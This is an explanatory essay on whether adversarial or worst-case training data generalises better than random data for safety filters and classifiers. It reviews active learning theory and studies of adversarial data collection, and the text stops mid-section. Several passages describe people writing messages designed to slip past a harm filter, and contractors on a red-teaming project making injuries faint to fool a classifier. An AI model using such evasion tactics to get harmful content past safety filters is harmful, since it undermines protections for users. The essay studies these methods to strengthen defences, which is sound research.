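# Why worst-case training data was expected to generalise better than random samples

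## The argument and the terms it needs

The people who train a machine-learning model choose the examples it learns from, usually by taking a random sample. For example, a company that wants a filter to block harmful replies from its chatbot might pull 10,000 replies at random from its logs, pay people to mark each one harmful or acceptable, and adjust the filter until its labels match theirs as often as possible. The alternative is worst-case data, which consists of examples that someone picks or writes because they are hard or harmful for a model.

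Many AI safety researchers expected a model trained on its hardest cases to behave better in unfamiliar situations than one trained on the same number of random cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, suggested training on worst-case data as one possible next step. Paid labelers would look for the model's "worst-case behaviors", and the developer would add them, with labels, to the training set. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported a project on the idea at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

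### Average-case and worst-case performance

Training on a random sample pushes down an average. Write f for the model, D for the population of inputs that the sample comes from, and ℓ(f, x) for the penalty on input x, which is zero when the model gets x right. Random sampling from D then lowers

average-case loss = E_{x∼D} [ ℓ(f, x) ],

which is the penalty to expect on a fresh draw from D. Worst-case performance puts a maximum in place of the average, taken over the set X of all inputs the model might meet:

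worst-case loss = max_{x∈X} ℓ(f, x).

Average and worst-case performance can differ widely. A filter that errs on one reply in a million has an excellent average, but its worst case is terrible if that one reply is a workable plan for a poisoning.

How much the gap matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers a setting where no single decision does much damage and developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens. Average-case performance is then good enough, because the model can train on the decisions that come up. Ziegler and colleagues consider the opposite setting, where a single failure may be catastrophic. They want a model that performs well on average at the intended task and never fails catastrophically in deployment. Ordinary training can miss catastrophic failures because the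 inputs that trigger them may come from outside the population the developer sampled, or may belong to it but be very rare.

An in-distribution test draws its inputs from the same population as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different source or population. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* states that a guarantee about average behaviour holds only while deployment resembles training.

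*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a further weakness of in-distribution tests with a well-known language dataset. A model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in items where it does follow, in either the training or the test data. A model can therefore score well by treating "cat" as a sign that the second sentence does not follow. The word is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A test cannot reveal a shortcut if it lacks the same kinds of examples as the training data.

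Gardner and colleagues describe the problem in terms of decision boundaries. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its output switches from one label to another, such as from "acceptable" to "harmful" for a filter. The correct label also has a boundary, which may be in a different place. To test how well the two match, Gardner and colleagues had experts slightly edit items from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. A model passes a cluster of related items only if it gets every item right. On some of the ten datasets they tried, performance fell by as much as 25% from the original test.

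### Where the training data enters a chatbot

A chatbot model in training is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that maps an input (the prompt) to an output (the reply). Developers commonly train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, labelers first write good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the policy learns to imitate them. Labelers then rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. Finally, the policy is trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using an algorithm that adjusts it to score well on the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the policy was trained mainly on ordinary use. Worst-case data could be added as harder prompts for the policy or harder comparisons for the reward model.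 Both would change the training examples while keeping the same objective. Ouyang and colleagues separately list the option of changing the objective so that the policy maximises its score under a limit on harmful behaviour.

Two procedures for finding hard examples recur in this literature. Adversarial training, in the general sense that Ziegler and colleagues give it, means searching for inputs on which a model does especially badly, training it on them, and usually repeating the search against the new model. The search can be automatic. In image recognition, where the method became well known, it mostly runs over an explicit perturbation set, such as all pixel changes below a certain size. In adversarial data collection, people search by writing inputs to fool a model they can query, and the developer trains on what they write. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau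 and colleagues, 2019), which Ouyang and colleagues cite for their suggestion, did this for a filter much like the one imagined above. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the filter would mark as safe, and the researchers then trained the filter on the messages that got through.

### Three things that "worst-case" has meant

The phrase has covered three sorts of example, and papers slide between them easily.

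A boundary example is one whose correct label would change if its content changed slightly. A failure example is an input on which a given model gives the wrong output. An egregious example is a failure example whose harm is severe and obvious to a person. Four replies from the imagined chatbot show how these three kinds of example differ.

| Reply, and what the filter does with it | Boundary example? | Failure example? | Egregious example? |
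|---|---|---|---|
| A warning never to mix two cleaning products, with a note on the fumes. The filter lets it through. | Yes | No | No |
| A remark that a neighbour's brakes are old and nobody would be surprised if they went. The filter lets it through. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A recipe for onion soup. The filter blocks it because it mentions a sharp knife. | No | Yes | No |
| Working instructions for poisoning a relative, in the form of a bedtime story. The filter lets it through. | No | Yes | Yes |

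The filter correctly accepts the cleaning advice, but a few more details would turn the warning into a recipe. The remark about the brakes could be a threat or gossip. If the labelers decide it is harmful, the filter has made a mistake that a careful person could also make. The soup and the bedtime story are easy for anyone to judge. Both are far from the correct boundary, and the filter gets them wrong because its own boundary is far from the correct one there.

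Once "close" is defined, the task alone determines which inputs are boundary examples, whereas failures depend on the model and can become successes after retraining. Gardner and colleagues therefore had their experts write examples without consulting a model, because examples chosen to beat one model reflect that model's quirks. They also distinguished their edits from the adversarial examples of image recognition, which change the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not.

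"Close" is hard to define for text. Adding "do not" before each step of the poisoning instructions may flip the label, although it changes hardly any words. Gardner and colleagues leave the measure of distance to expert judgement. The table does the same, and a reply is close if a small change in its meaning, more than in its wording, would flip its label.

Confusing the three causes practical problems, because the collection method decides which sort a developer gets. Redwood aimed to rule out catastrophes, but Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, judged most of the failures that the contractors had written "rather borderline". The contractors were told to get the lowest score they could from an injury filter with text that still described an injury, and the easiest way to do so was to make the injury faint.

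### The four premises

Nobody seems to have written the argument out in full, but the case for worst-case data rests on four premises:

1. A label on a boundary example gives a learner more information than a label on a random example.
2. Hard examples expose shortcuts.
3. A policy's own failures are too rare to turn up in a random sample.
4. What a model learns from hard cases carries over to easier cases and to unfamiliar ones.

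The conclusion is that, for the same number of labels, worst-case data yields better behaviour in unfamiliar situations than random data does.

Premise 1 concerns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. Correctly labelling a thousand more soup recipes as acceptable would do little to establish where a warning about fumes becomes instructions for making them, but labelling a handful of replies like the cleaning advice would help much more.

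Premise 2 rests on the idea that a shortcut survives as long as it keeps giving the right answer. If most harmful replies in the training data contain swear words, a filter can do well by counting swear words. An example that breaks the pattern, such as a politely worded threat, penalises the filter for using that shortcut. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) describe the hope behind the method, which is that models trained on harder data should rely less on superficial patterns and so be less brittle. The offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues collected did contain profanity less often when workers had to get past the filter: under 3%, compared with about 18% when workers simply wrote them.

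Premise 3 follows from arithmetic. If a policy fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure among n random draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer who can closely inspect a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, and whose model will then produce hundreds of millions. If p is one in a million, the chance of seeing any failure in 50,000 inspected outputs is about 5%, while 200 million outputs in deployment would contain about 200 failures. The obvious remedy is to search for failures deliberately, provided that the search finds the kind that matters.

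The three premises need different kinds of examples. Premise 1 is about boundary examples. Premise 2 needs examples on which the shortcut and the correct label disagree, which may be near the boundary or far from it. Premise 3 is about failures, and in safety work especially egregious ones. A dataset that suits one premise well can therefore be nearly useless for another, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

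They all concern efficiency, meaning how much a developer learns about the task or the model from each label. None of them covers how the model will behave on inputs unlike those it trained on. Premise 2 comes closest, since shortcuts are a main reason models fail on such inputs. But exposing a shortcut only shows that the old rule was wrong. The filter that stops counting swear words may learn to recognise threats, or it may pick up some other habit that fits the new examples, such as flagging very polite sentences. Part of premise 4 is that it will learn to recognise threats.

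So the conclusion depends on premise 4, which contains two claims, one about easier cases and one about unfamiliar cases. The claim about easier cases has to be tested for a trained model. A person who can spot a veiled threat can surely spot a plain one, but a model's training set of veiled threats may contain no plain ones.

The claim about unfamiliar cases is harder to support. Kaushik and colleagues point out that no method can learn a classifier that is robust to a change of distribution without further assumptions. Work on language usually assumes, mostly implicitly, that each input has one right answer and that the rule from inputs to answers is the same everywhere. Both assumptions are doubtful when classifying harm. For example, the fumes advice is fine from a household chatbot but perhaps less so in a conversation about revenge.

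Ziegler and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives a model an incentive to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs". Such coverage can partly replace premise 4. If the search found every kind of catastrophic input, hardly any unfamiliar kinds would remain, so the model would need to generalise little. The less of the space the search covers, the more the argument depends on generalisation from known failures to undiscovered ones.

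### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can test the conclusion by comparing a model trained on worst-case data with one trained on random or ordinary data. Three things can make the result unreliable.

One confound is the amount of data. If hard examples are added to the ordinary set, any gain may come from the extra labels. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by removing one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so that all their classifiers trained on 166,210 labels. The same number of labels can still cost different amounts. Kaushik and colleagues paid every writer $0.75 for a set of five questions, and those writing against a model got another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so a fully successful set cost twice as much as an ordinary one. A comparison at equal cost would therefore use more ordinary examples than adversarial ones. Whether to match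 the number of labels or the cost depends on whether the question is how much a model learns from each kind of example or how best to spend a budget.

Label quality can also differ between the two sets. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, and someone rewarded for fooling a model can succeed by writing a question with no clear answer. Many such questions would make worst-case data look worse than it is. Kaushik and colleagues had a separate group of workers check about a fifth of the questions, and they threw out everything by any writer who failed at least 20% of the checks. They also randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model to fool, gave all groups the same passages, and matched the sets by number of questions per passage. Differences between the sets then come from how the questions were collected, not from who wrote them or which passages they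 were about.

The test set matters most for premise 4, and it should resemble neither kind of training data, as an experiment by Dinan and colleagues shows. They collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers trying to beat the filter and 3,000 from workers who had no filter to beat, and added safe messages to both sets. After three rounds, they tested the model trained on each set on both kinds of message. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of blocked messages that were offensive.

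| Training data | Test on ordinary messages | Test on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial | 83.7 | 67.6 |

Each model does better on the kind of data it was trained on, so either column alone would make one model look better overall. The original filter scores exactly zero in the right-hand column because every adversarial message had to get past it to be included. Kaushik and colleagues also tested on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, which is much closer to a neutral comparison.

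The same problem affects the attack success rate, a common measure for chatbots, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If the policy was trained on examples of that attack, a low rate is an in-distribution result, even if the requests look hostile.

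## Why examples near the decision boundary carry more information

Of the four premises, the first has the most developed theory. The theory comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a developer or an algorithm chooses which inputs people will label.

### Finding a cut-off by bisection

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 measures how much practical detail about a poison a reply contains. Replies below some cut-off t are acceptable, replies above it are harmful, and labelers never make mistakes. The developer wants to find t to within 0.001.

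A developer who can choose which replies to label starts with one at 0.5. If the label is "harmful", t is in the lower half, and the developer next labels a reply at 0.25. If it is "acceptable", the next reply is at 0.75. Each label halves the interval that must contain t, so k labels leave an interval of width 2⁻ᵏ. Ten labels leave a width of 1/1024, just under 0.001.

Now suppose the replies arrive at random, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the cut-off at the highest reply labeled acceptable. This estimate is within 0.001 of t only if at least one reply fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just below t. Any one reply misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so all n replies miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, which takes about 3,000 labels. Setting the cut-off halfway between the highest acceptable and the lowest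 harmful reply would still take about 1,500.

Labelling random replies is inefficient because most of the labels are predictable. After 1,000 labels, the gap between the highest acceptable and the lowest harmful reply is about 0.002 wide on average. Only about one new reply in 500 falls inside it, and the developer could have predicted the labels of the rest. A bisection query always falls in the middle of the gap, so its label is as informative as the first one.

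In general, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels on randomly drawn replies, but only log₂(1/ε) if the developer chooses which replies to label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of a task that needs a million random labels or about 20 chosen ones. The developer still needs about 1/ε unlabeled replies to choose from, because a smaller pool may not contain one near the boundary t.

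Support vector machines, a type of classifier that was very popular before deep learning, are another example. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, training picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. The few examples that touch the margin, called support vectors, completely determine the boundary, so a developer could delete all the others, retrain, and get the same classifier. But the developer has to label the others to learn which examples are support vectors. A soup recipe far from the boundary has no effect when its label is "acceptable", but the boundary would have had to move if the label had been "harmful".

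### How far the saving extends

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) extended the idea to rules with many inputs. The developer first fixes a class of candidate rules, such as all flat boundaries. At any point in training, the surviving rules are those that fit every label collected so far. The inputs on which at least two surviving rules disagree form the region of uncertainty. The algorithm requests labels only inside this region, because the surviving rules already agree on every other input. In the cut-off example, the region is the gap around t.

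How much this saves depends on how quickly the region shrinks. Steve Hanneke, a learning theorist, introduced a measure of this in 2007 called the disagreement coefficient. Let h\* be the true rule and B(h\*, r) the set of candidate rules that differ from it on at most a share r of inputs. DIS(B(h\*, r)) is the set of inputs on which any two of those rules disagree, and P gives its share of the population. The coefficient is then

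θ = sup_{r>0} P[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r.

When the true rule is a cut-off, the rules within r of it have cut-offs up to r away on either side. They disagree over a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2. When θ is small, nearly correct rules can disagree only on a small share of inputs, and each label from that share eliminates many of them.

If the labels contain no errors and the true rule is among the candidates, the method of Cohn and colleagues needs on the order of θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Random labeling needs on the order of d/ε. The saving therefore remains exponential in more complicated problems as long as θ stays moderate.

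It is easy to find problems where searching for the boundary saves few labels. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* considers rules that mark an interval, as if harmful replies lay on a line with acceptable ones on both sides. The developer cannot start bisecting until a labelled example falls inside the interval. If the interval contains a share p of all inputs, finding it takes about 1/p labels, and bisection then locates its two ends with few more. An interval with a tenth of the inputs takes about ten labels to find, but one with a thousandth takes about a thousand, so a developer who wants an error rate of 0.001 might as well label at random.

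This case is a problem for safety because premise 3 is about such rare pockets of bad behaviour. Labels near the boundary locate the edges of a known pocket more precisely, but they do little to help the developer find others.

### Noise near the boundary

Judgements of harm violate both conditions for the exponential saving, because labelers make mistakes and disagree, and the class of rules may not contain the right one. Let ν be the lowest error rate of any rule in the class, and let ε now be the error beyond ν that the developer will accept. For small ε, random labeling needs on the order of dν/ε² labels. The best bound in Dasgupta's survey for an active method is about θdν²/ε², and in the worst case no method can do better than dν²/ε².

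The saving is then at most a factor of about 1/ν. For ε = 0.001, ignoring d, θ and constants, a learner without noise needs 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones. If ν is 5%, it needs 50,000 random labels or 2,500 chosen ones, a twentyfold saving. If ν is 20%, the saving is fivefold.

It was long unclear whether even this advantage held generally, since a large θ could cancel it. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that an algorithm can remove θ from the leading term, so every class of rules benefits when ν is above zero, by a factor that depends on ν.

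Practical results are consistent with this. Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, which labels the inputs where the current model's predictions are least certain. Across 21 datasets, it saved the most labels where the final classifier made the fewest errors. Mussmann and Dasgupta, in *Constants Matter*, analysed a simple setting in which the model has the right form but the labels are partly random. The excess error fell in inverse proportion to the number of labels under both active and random selection, so choosing the examples could improve only the constant factor.

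The location of label errors matters as well as their number. In one set of simulations, Dasgupta spread 10,000 inputs evenly along a line with the cut-off at 0.5. Random errors in 10% or 20% of the labels did little harm. The same share of errors concentrated near the cut-off was harder for the active method to handle, because its region of uncertainty became noisier as it shrank.

Labelers probably disagree about harm mostly near the boundary. If they split 90 to 10 on a reply, the majority vote of three labelers is right at least 95% of the time. If they split 51 to 49, reaching that accuracy takes nearly 7,000 labels. An example can therefore be too close to the boundary to be worth labeling. The remark about the neighbour's brakes may be one such example, and the contractors on Redwood's injury project produced many borderline texts like it.

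*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) uses the term "noise-seeking" for active learners' tendency to request labels for examples whose possible labels are almost equally likely. The paper proposes letting the classifier abstain on these examples, which restores an exponential saving in labels but leaves someone else to decide those cases.

### What boundary labels leave undetermined

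Even perfect labels at one part of the boundary may not help locate another part. If the cut-off example had a second input, the topic of the reply, each of 100 topics could have its own cut-off for practical detail. Ten labels would locate the cut-off for poisons but leave the other 99 unknown. Finding all 100 cut-offs by bisection would take about 1,000 labels.

With 3,000 random labels, the developer gets about 30 per topic, enough to locate any given cut-off to within about 0.1 with 95% confidence. These estimates are crude, but they cover every topic. If the developer instead used all 3,000 labels near the boundary for poisons, the filter would be extremely precise for poisons, but the developer would not know where to set the cut-off for cars.

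An assumption about how the cut-offs are related lets the developer estimate those that were not measured. Suppose a number s between 0 and 1 replaces the topics, and the cut-off changes linearly with s. Bisecting at s = 0 and s = 1 takes 20 labels and locates the whole line to within 0.001. Bisecting at s = 0 and s = 0.1 also takes 20 labels, but extending the line to s = 1 magnifies small errors, so the estimate there can be off by 0.019. If the true boundary bends after s = 0.1, the estimate can be off by much more, and the developer could not detect this from the 20 labels.

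All 40 of those labels are close to the boundary. Whether they are a good choice depends on how they are spread along it and whether the straight-line assumption is true. Premise 4 depends on a similar assumption about the trained model. The theorems above do not justify that assumption, because they measure error on the population that supplied the pool and give no guarantee for a topic missing from the pool.

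Practical methods can miss regions even inside the pool. Tracking every surviving rule is impossible for a neural network, so uncertainty sampling uses only the current model. Dasgupta's survey shows how this can fail, using the example of a cut-off on a line where the inputs fall into four groups. For the filter, these groups are as follows.

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | Correct label |
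|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Acceptable |
| Second | 5% | Harmful |
| Third | 5% | Acceptable in the left half, harmful in the right half |
| Fourth | 45% | Harmful |

A small random sample will probably contain only inputs from the two large groups. The first estimate of the cut-off then falls about midway between them, inside the third group. The inputs nearest to it are also in the third group, so the next query and every later one go there. The estimate settles in the middle of that group and marks everything to the left as acceptable, including the entire second group, which gives an error rate of 5%. A cut-off between the first two groups would be wrong only on the left half of the third, or 2.5% of inputs. More labels never correct the mistake because none come from the second group.

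A method that kept every cut-off not yet ruled out would avoid this problem. After the first sample, those would include every cut-off between the two large groups, so inputs from the second group would still be eligible for labelling.

Cohn and colleagues found the same failure in a neural network with two inputs. The correct rule had two separate positive regions, but the initial random sample included no positive example from one of them. They then repeatedly labeled inputs on which the network gave an intermediate output. After ten rounds, the labeled examples were concentrated around the region the network had already found, and it still missed the other. The researchers attributed this to the training algorithm, which tends to draw sharp distinctions and become "overly confident" where it has no data, making a model's uncertainty a poor guide there.

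### Choosing hard examples from an existing pool

The usual test on real data compares a model trained on a selected subset of an existing dataset with one trained on a random subset of the same size. This is narrower than asking people to write new examples that fool a model, because the selection can only include examples already in the dataset.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) report the most favourable result for premise 1 in *Dataset Cartography*. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on general text, on four labelled datasets. During training, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's correct label. They called an example ambiguous if this probability varied widely between passes through the data, hard to learn if it stayed low, and easy to learn if it stayed high. They then trained fresh copies of the model on the most ambiguous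 third of each dataset.

The table gives accuracy in percent on tests from outside each training dataset. SNLI and MultiNLI involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, WinoGrande involves choosing which of two nouns fills a blank, and QNLI is a question-answering task.

| Training dataset | Out-of-distribution test | Random third | Ambiguous third | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
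| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 85.6 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 60.4 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 64.6 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.7 |

On out-of-distribution tests, the ambiguous third beat the random third by two to nearly six points and beat the full dataset every time. It came within about one point of the full dataset on in-distribution tests. A smaller follow-up, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), also reported excellent out-of-distribution performance from mostly ambiguous subsets, while easy subsets did best in distribution.

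This is evidence that some training examples improve out-of-distribution accuracy more than others, which the theory does not guarantee. It is weaker evidence for labeling near the boundary. Swayamdipta and colleagues had to train on the full labeled dataset to find the ambiguous examples, so they saved no labeling. And an example on which a model's predictions fluctuate during training isn't necessarily close to the correct boundary. On WinoGrande, they also tried ordinary uncertainty sampling, which is closer to the strategy premise 1 supports. It improved in-distribution accuracy from 73.3% to 75.7%, but its out-of-distribution accuracy was 85.7%, practically the same as random selection.

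Training on ambiguous examples alone also failed when there were too few of them. A model trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less performed at chance, even after several restarts, although random subsets of similar and even very small sizes still worked. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples made training succeed. This counts against the claim in premise 4 that learning from hard cases carries over to easier ones, since a model trained only on hard cases sometimes failed to learn.

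Many of the hard-to-learn examples turned out to have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels, trained a simple detector to identify the flipped examples by the model's low confidence, and ran it on the original data. Two of them then relabeled samples by hand without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples the detector flagged were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. A developer who simply collects the examples that are hardest for a model will therefore collect many labeling errors.

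Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that whether it helps to keep the hard examples depends on the size of the starting dataset. They analysed a simple linear classifier trained on labels from another, and ranked its training examples by their distance from the decision boundary. When the starting dataset was large, training on the closest examples beat training on a random selection. When it was small, the closest examples did worse than random ones, and the most distant did better. Their explanation is that easy examples give the rough position of the boundary and hard ones add detail, which is of little use until the rough position is known. The same reversal appeared in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

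Dasgupta had seen something similar in a simulation with ten inputs, where the best possible error was 5%. Active learning had no advantage until the error fell to about 8%. From there, it needed 50 labels to come close to the minimum, while random labeling needed about 500.

This suggests that the best choice of safety data varies by subject. A developer with thousands of labels on poisons may gain most from boundary examples about poisons, but plain, obvious examples are probably more useful for a kind of harm that the dataset barely covers.

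Sorscher and colleagues also studied rankings produced by an imperfect model. The examples closest to that model's boundary may be far from the correct one. In their theory, if the two boundaries are 10 degrees apart, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. They also compared ten measures of difficulty, some existing and some new, on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Most performed poorly, and the best ones allowed them to discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every measure made the imbalance between classes worse, so they also had to keep the classes artificially balanced.

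The results were more encouraging for fine-tuning, where a model pretrained on a large image collection did at least as well with a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. Such a model has presumably already learned roughly where the decision boundary lies. Chatbots are also trained extensively before anyone labels their replies, so examples near the boundary may help their developers more often than the simple theory implies, at least on subjects that the earlier training covered well.

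Another difficulty is that a dataset usually stays in use after the model that helped to select it has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested what happens when a different model is trained on the data. They used a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network to classify text from four datasets of reviews, questions and other short texts. Each classifier started with a small random sample and then repeatedly selected more examples for labeling. Lowell and colleagues trained all three classifiers on each selection and compared them with the same classifiers trained on random samples of the same size, averaging over ten runs.

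Lowell and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data they had selected themselves outperformed those trained on random data in 60.9% of cases, but in only 37.5% when a different classifier had selected the data. On movie reviews, for instance, one neural network scored 67.2% with random data, 67.0% with its own selection and 65.1% with the support vector machine's. The differences are mostly small, and on a second task, finding names in text, selected data consistently helped both the original model and its successor. But a developer has to choose a selection method in advance, and none of the tested methods was reliably better than random selection when the data was passed to a new classifier.

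Those earlier experiments used much simpler models than today's, and newer models may resemble each other more. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) repeated the test with pretrained language models of the RoBERTa generation. Training one model on examples selected by another was generally reasonable, though on most datasets it worked for some combinations and failed for others. It worked better when the two models would have selected similar examples in a similar order.

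## Whether hard examples remove shortcuts: controlled tests with human writers

People can write examples that an existing pool lacks. If almost every harmful reply in a company's logs contains a swear word, for example, they can write polite threats. If premise 2 is right, training on such examples will make a model stop relying on its shortcuts. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups tested this by paying people to write examples that a model gets wrong.

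### How a shortcut survives, and how it can reverse

Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and a swear word appears in 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the acceptable ones. A filter that only checks for swear words is right 95% of the time. In a random sample of 1,000 labelled replies, about 950 fit this shortcut and 50 contradict it, split roughly evenly between harmful replies without swear words and acceptable replies with them. Learning the intended rule can therefore raise the filter's score on the sample by at most about five percentage points.

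Models often learn the shortcut because it is simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a small neural network. In its task, the correct label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, so neither feature predicts the label alone. A third feature correlates with the label. During training, this third feature competes with the correct rule and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the correlation is at its strongest. Such a model can be accurate on average but no better than chance on data where the correlation is absent or reversed. The swear-word filter would have this problem in a workplace chat where threats contain no swear words.

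A person trying to beat the filter will soon find that polite threats get through. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) expected such attempts to correct shortcuts more or less automatically, because people can exploit a shortcut as long as a model relies on it, and their examples remain useful for training "until the bias is mitigated".

Whether this works depends on the mix of examples. Suppose the developer trains a new filter on 1,000 replies that all fooled the old one, and every harmful reply is polite while every acceptable one contains a swear word. The new filter can get all 1,000 right by reversing the old shortcut and treating swearing as a sign that a reply is acceptable, but it will then be wrong on 95% of ordinary replies.

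A very simple classifier shows where the sign changes. Let q be the share of training examples on which the cue gives the right label, and code the cue as +1 for a swear word and −1 for none. If a logistic classifier has only this input, the best-fitting weight is

w = ln( q / (1 − q) ),

where a positive weight means that swearing counts towards "harmful".

| Training set of 1,000 replies | Share on which the cue is right | Weight on the cue |
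|---|---|---|
| All random | 95% | +2.9 |
| 526 random, 474 failures | 50% | 0 |
| 250 random, 750 failures | 24% | −1.2 |
| All failures | 0% | Negative without limit |

The cue becomes useless when failures make up slightly under half the set. A developer who knew about the cue could aim for that balance. But a real model relies on many cues of different strengths, and a mix that makes one useless may leave another too strong or reverse it.

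With only two labels, the same problem applies to the old model as a whole. Every example it got wrong has the label it did not predict, so a new model can fit the entire set by learning to predict the opposite of what the old one predicts. This does not work for tasks with many possible answers, but a new model could still learn to avoid the kinds of answer the old one tended to give.

### Two early datasets

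Nie and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task tested by the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets. They gave each writer a passage and a target label ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither") and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Over three rounds against increasingly strong models, they collected about 163,000 training examples. When they replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, its accuracy on adversarial examples from the first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI tests changed by half a percentage point or less.

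Nie and colleagues also kept the writers' unsuccessful attempts, and fewer than one in five of the examples in this set had fooled the model. This mix should limit the risk of reversing a cue, by the arithmetic above.

One test for a well-known shortcut hid the passage and showed the model only the second sentence. Judging whether that sentence follows from the passage should require seeing both, yet RoBERTa still got 71.8% of SNLI items right. After training on the adversarial data in the same way, it scored between about 42% and 51% on the three adversarial tests, where chance is 33%, so the shortcut was weaker but still there.

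The gains also depended on which weaknesses the writers had targeted. In the first round, 38% of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed involved numbers or quantities. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. On a test of whether irrelevant shared words mislead the model, the score fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.4%. Both comparisons added data without removing any, so the gain in numerical reasoning may partly come from the extra examples.

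Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, found that training on hard examples lowered performance on ordinary inputs. Their writers asked questions about short passages, and the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered wrongly. They collected 10,000 training questions for each of three models: the older BiDAF, BERT, and the stronger RoBERTa. For comparison, they took 10,000 questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard dataset whose questions people wrote without trying to fool a model.

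The table shows RoBERTa's score after training on each set. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Natural Questions and DROP are datasets from other sources, and DROP was also built using a model to reject easy questions.

| Training questions | Test on SQuAD | Test on questions that fooled RoBERTa | Test on Natural Questions | Test on DROP |
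|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 22.1 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

All three adversarial sets greatly improved scores on the two adversarial tests, but on ordinary questions, scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger. A weak model fails on many normal questions, so its failures still resemble ordinary data, whereas RoBERTa answers most normal questions correctly and people have to write unusual ones to fool it. The questions that fooled BiDAF improved the score on Natural Questions by about four points, one of the few clear gains on outside data not written adversarially.

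Bartolo and colleagues removed the loss by adding ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all 87,599 SQuAD questions. After training on those and the 10,000 questions that had fooled RoBERTa, it scored 86.5, and its score on questions of that kind rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

Some of the failures were specific to one training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds, it gave exactly the right answer to 19% of the test questions that the original model had got wrong.

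### A randomised experiment

In both projects, the ordinary data came from different writers at different times, so the model in the loop was not the only difference. Kaushik and colleagues removed this confound with the random assignment and matched passages described earlier. They had 741 people write questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, five for each passage a person saw. One group tried to fool BERT, another a newer model called ELECTRA, and a third had no model to fool. Each group produced about 50,000 questions.

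The researchers then built three training sets for BERT. For each passage, they counted the questions that had fooled BERT and took that many questions for every set:

- The "fooling" set contained exactly the questions that had fooled BERT.
- The "all attempts" set was a random choice from everything the BERT group had written about the passage, whether or not it had worked.
- The "standard" set was a random choice from the group without a model.

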